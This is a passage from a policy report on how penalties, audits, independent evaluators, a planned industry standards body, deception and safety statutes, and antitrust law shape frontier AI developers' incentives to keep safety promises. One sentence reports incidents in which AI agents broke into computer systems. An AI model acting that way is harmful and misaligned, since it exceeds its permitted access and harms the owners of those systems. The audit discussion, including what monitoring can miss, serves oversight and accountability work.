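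*p* > 2 − *F*

With an expected penalty (*F*) of 1.5, A complies if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to comply. That threshold rises to 80% when *F* is 1.2 and falls to 20% when *F* is 1.8. As with the expected loss from an accident, the companies still face a prisoner's dilemma when *F* is below 1, and complying is better for each company whatever the other does when *F* is above 2. Unlike an accident, a law can also make a company pay for harm to other people.

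A penalty between 1 and 2 also makes trust easier, because each company knows the other faces the same fine. But two companies that still distrust each other will both defect and risk the fine.

A penalty that applies to only one of the companies can leave that company worse off than no penalty. Suppose A faces an expected penalty of 2.5 and B, which operates in another country, faces none. A complies whatever B does. B then defects and gets 4, while A gets −1 instead of the 1 it would have got without the law. A company that would accept a strict law for everyone therefore has a good reason to oppose one that exempts its main rival.

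### What an audit adds to an evaluation

A fine deters companies only if someone can find the breach, and testing a model may not reveal it. The breach could involve a version that only the company's staff use, or a decision by managers to ignore a test result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed that outsiders examine the whole company. Auditors would use confidential information to check the company's safety and security claims, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere.

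They described four ways in which a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the company:

- The company may have other models that are more dangerous than the one the evaluator saw.
- It may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the test.
- A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm as part of a larger system that chains many steps together.
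- The public product may be well protected while the model's weights are not, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the protections.

An auditor therefore also has to look at how the company uses its computers, which could reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned, and at who makes decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues defined four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust:

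| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and anything the company conceals |
| 2. Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Carelessness, and selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
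| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommended the first level for all frontier developers and the second, in the near term, for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought the third level might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if people soon invested heavily in the methods. They described the cost estimates as very uncertain. Even so, a million dollars is little to a company that spends billions on computing, so the fee is unlikely to deter a leading developer from having a second-level audit. Possible leaks, demands on staff time and unwelcome findings are more plausible deterrents.

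The two lower levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. They therefore suit information problems, where the company wants to know its own faults, but are much less suitable for a company that gains by breaking its promises. Brundage and colleagues also thought that higher levels may be appropriate when companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

In the penalty calculation, a better audit raises the chance of detection. Suppose the fine is 6 and audits at the first three levels would catch 5%, 25% and 50% of serious breaches (these percentages are invented). The expected penalty would then be 0.3, 1.5 or 3. The companies would still have a prisoner's dilemma at the first level, but they would have an assurance problem at the second and no reason to defect at the third. If there is no fine and nobody outside the company sees the report, the expected penalty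 is zero at every level, which is a weakness of the White House Accord.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models, filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues suggested reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, holding a new review after each major release or incident, and using software to monitor changes in between. A certificate would lapse when the conditions it was based on changed. They also wanted auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company with something to hide would do better to refuse.

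### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the result

Auditors have their own motivation problem if the company they examine also pays them. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for an audit and is likely to hire the same firm for another four years. If the auditor expects a harsh report to end the contract, it stands to lose $4 million, even if this year's fee does not depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues noted that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and their third level would require someone other than the company to pay.

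Spreading an auditor's income over many clients would help keep it independent, but there are few frontier AI developers. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. If one firm audited all six signatories of the White House Accord for equal fees and did no other work, each would provide about 17% of its fees. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15%, and at least 11 to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also work for other kinds of companies.

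An auditor's other work for the same client can also create a conflict of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gave the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then reports favourably on them. She also warned that customers may mistake a good report on a narrow subject for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's company sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from rules that require accredited assessors, but neither of her points depends on that.

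Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and senior managers, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary or an edited version. A report that only the board sees can still help if managers have hidden a problem from the directors. It helps much less when the directors themselves want to launch, because customers, staff and officials cannot react to a finding they never hear about.

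An evaluator who works inside a developer for months faces the same pressures, and depends on the company for daily access too. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to let such evaluators in, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set five conditions:

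1. **Independence.** Developers must not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and no payment may depend on what they find.
2. **Several evaluators.** Each company takes in more than one organisation, covering different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, methods and terms of access. The company may remove material only for a limited set of reasons and within a limited time.
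4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection against vindictive lawsuits, and funding that will continue if they embarrass the company.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable work, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The conditions on independence and retaliation concern the evaluator's motives, and the access condition concerns what the evaluator can find out. The letter does not bar the company from paying for the work, so it is less strict about money than the third level of audit.

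The condition on openness has a large exception that lets a company remove material to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic could argue that this exception covers its redactions of METR's evidence. A stricter version would let someone other than the company decide whether a redaction is justified. The Forum has also published AEF-1, a standard set of contract terms for evaluators, which METR and a few others have begun to use. Common terms make it harder for a company to choose whichever evaluator asks for the least.

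### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Somebody still has to decide who counts as a competent auditor, and three of the largest developers want to set up a body to do this. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an early version in July 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the body, the government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, passing them would become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

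Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body funded by its members, but nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join by law. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally has to leave the business.

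Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that Trump administration officials were discussing something similar, an independent regulator that would vet models with advice from the industry. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But a draft executive order that would have provided federal oversight failed to win enough support within the administration, and the companies decided to go ahead without it.

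*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reporting up to 28 September on a body the three companies plan to create, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody had said what it could do to a company that broke its rules. The Information, which first reported the plan, relied on people familiar with it, so the details may have changed.

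The Authority does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. A news aggregator claimed that it formally launched in October, but neither the companies nor any established news outlet seems to have confirmed this. The founders were aiming for the end of 2026 or early 2027.

The Authority's three reported functions all address information and coordination problems. Developers would know which tests to run and how to describe an incident, and the companies that signed the White House Accord would have a list of qualified auditors. The Authority could perform these functions well without the power to punish.

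Restraint is different, because a company can leave a voluntary body that punishes it. Suppose membership is worth 2 points to a company because it reassures customers and pleases officials. A company fined 5 points would do better to resign and lose 2, so the Authority cannot take more from a member than membership is worth. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most 0.5, and the companies still have a prisoner's dilemma. The Authority would have to detect more than half of all breaches to create even an assurance problem. FINRA's penalties are much stronger because its members cannot resign and continue selling securities to the public.

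Customers or governments could make membership worth more. Brundage and colleagues recommended that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence. A company that would lose a $500 million contract if it lost its certificate has a strong reason to keep the certificate, even though no law requires one.

FINRA relies on public oversight that the new body would lack. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concluded from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The planned Authority would also repeat the problem of who pays, because if three companies provide most of its budget, the people who certify auditors will depend on the companies that the auditors examine. A board with an independent majority, as Hassabis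 proposed, would reduce that dependence, but it is unclear whether the founders have kept this part of his plan.

### Laws that give a promise force

A company can sometimes face legal trouble for breaking a promise that no law required it to make. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, but it has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices. If a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then releases one without outside testing, the claim is false. A statement that it "aims to" arrange such tests is much harder to challenge.

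The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It more often obtains an order forbidding the company to repeat the deception, and a company that breaks the order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reported that the FTC had begun investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems. The law firm expected the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives.

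Deception law adds legal risk to breaking a clear promise, and therefore to making one. A company can avoid this risk by promising nothing. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to change "we will" to "we may", which would reduce its legal risk without making its models safer. The company can also avoid deceiving future customers by openly withdrawing a promise. Deception law is therefore most useful against a company that wants credit for a firm promise but does not intend to keep it.

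Statutes can close part of this gap by requiring companies to make commitments. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* noted that Congress had several bipartisan proposals before it, including mandatory audits and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but had passed none of them by November 2026. Some states and the European Union have gone further:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
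|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Audits begin in 2028 | Have an independent auditor check compliance every year |
| EU AI Act | Duties for the most capable general-purpose models began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, and report incidents |

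The maximum penalties differ enormously. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it, which would harm the developer far more than a fine if the order came just after a launch.

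To compare these amounts with the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma, suppose one point is worth $50 million. A California fine of $1 million then equals 0.02 points, so the company would gain by defecting even if the fine were certain. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, or 12 points. A chance of just over 8% of paying it would turn the dilemma into an assurance problem, and a chance of about 17% would make compliance the best choice whatever the rival did. These are maximum fines, and regulators often impose much less.

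California's penalties are therefore far too small to stop a leading developer from launching a valuable model. They may be large enough to make it publish a document that costs little to write, which is most of what the law requires. A court case would also embarrass the company and could make internal records public, so the total harm to the company from a breach may be many times the fine.

California's law makes a developer's own framework binding while that framework is in force. But the company decides what to put in the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. The Illinois audits may have the same limitation if they check only whether a company follows its own framework. European law is more demanding on this point because it requires developers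 of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, whatever they have promised in their own documents.

Prosecutors can reward good practice as well as punish misconduct. On 3 December 2026 the US Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reported that it emphasises independent testing, continued monitoring and limits on what automated systems can do without human approval. The guidance creates no new offence, but prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges, so a developer with a serious audit may have more to show them after an accident.

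### Joint safety action and competition law

The law can also discourage companies from cooperating. American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement among AI companies to delay their models could look like such a limit. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) pointed out that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful cooperation, even if the companies would win. His examples of possible cooperation between developers include joint testing, reports of accidents and near misses, shared computing power and agreed pauses.

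After Amodei's call to slow down, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials of both parties were sceptical. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect the leading companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that real safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

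The reply is convincing for some kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about hacking threats, such as the signature of a new virus, without breaking antitrust law. Telling a rival about a jailbreak that works on its model is very similar. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests. For example, they can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan.

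An agreement to slow down is a much harder case. It would limit when companies release products and how quickly they improve them, which the law normally expects rivals to decide separately. Mondaq's lawyers thought the 2014 policy does not necessarily cover such an agreement. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would not fully protect the companies either, because private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

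Antitrust law thus restricts companies least when they mainly need to share information or settle on a common format, and most when they would have to agree to give something up. This makes sense, because an agreement that is hard to sustain without penalties often stops companies from competing for customers. But it means that companies with a motivation problem may be unable to solve it through a private contract with fines, even if they all want one.

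There are two main ways around this. A law could require every developer to wait, which would not depend on an agreement between rivals. Companies could also slow down without an agreement, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each watches the other's progress and responds. American law generally lets a company react on its own to what its rivals visibly do. But if companies learn about each other's progress by exchanging confidential release plans, the exchange could be evidence of a secret agreement. An independent evaluator that publishes the same limited facts about every company would be safer than private calls between chief executives.

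### Whether the leading companies write rules to suit themselves

Joint standards could shield leading companies from competition even if the standards were legal, as Ferguson's remark about moats suggests. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

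The simplest way a rule can favour large companies is by imposing fixed costs. A $1 million audit takes 0.01% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% at a start-up that earns $5 million. Rules can avoid this by exempting small companies. Hassabis's plan would exempt start-ups and academic systems, and California applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

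The content of the rules could exclude rivals more effectively. For example, a standard might require developers to monitor how customers use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this because most customers reach their models through the companies' own servers. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot see what people do with it, so it would fail the standard however careful it was. The rule might still be justified, since a dangerous model that anyone can download is hard to control. But companies that sell access through their own servers should not be the only ones to decide whether it is justified.

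Critics have interests too. Cohere competes with the companies Gomez accused, and its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that SaferAI rated, so it would probably have to change more than most companies to meet a demanding standard. A rule that profits incumbents can still be a good one. Airlines with good maintenance benefit when the law grounds badly maintained aircraft, and so do passengers. The companies that build frontier models also know the most about them, and a standard written without their help could easily miss the real dangers.

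The Authority's first standards will be better evidence than anyone's stated motives. Gomez will have a strong case if the standards mostly describe what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already do, and cause trouble only for Cohere, Mistral AI and developers of downloadable models. The charge will be much weaker if the standards require the founders to delay releases or publish findings they would rather keep private, because a company that only wanted to keep out competitors would have chosen rules that were easier for it to follow.
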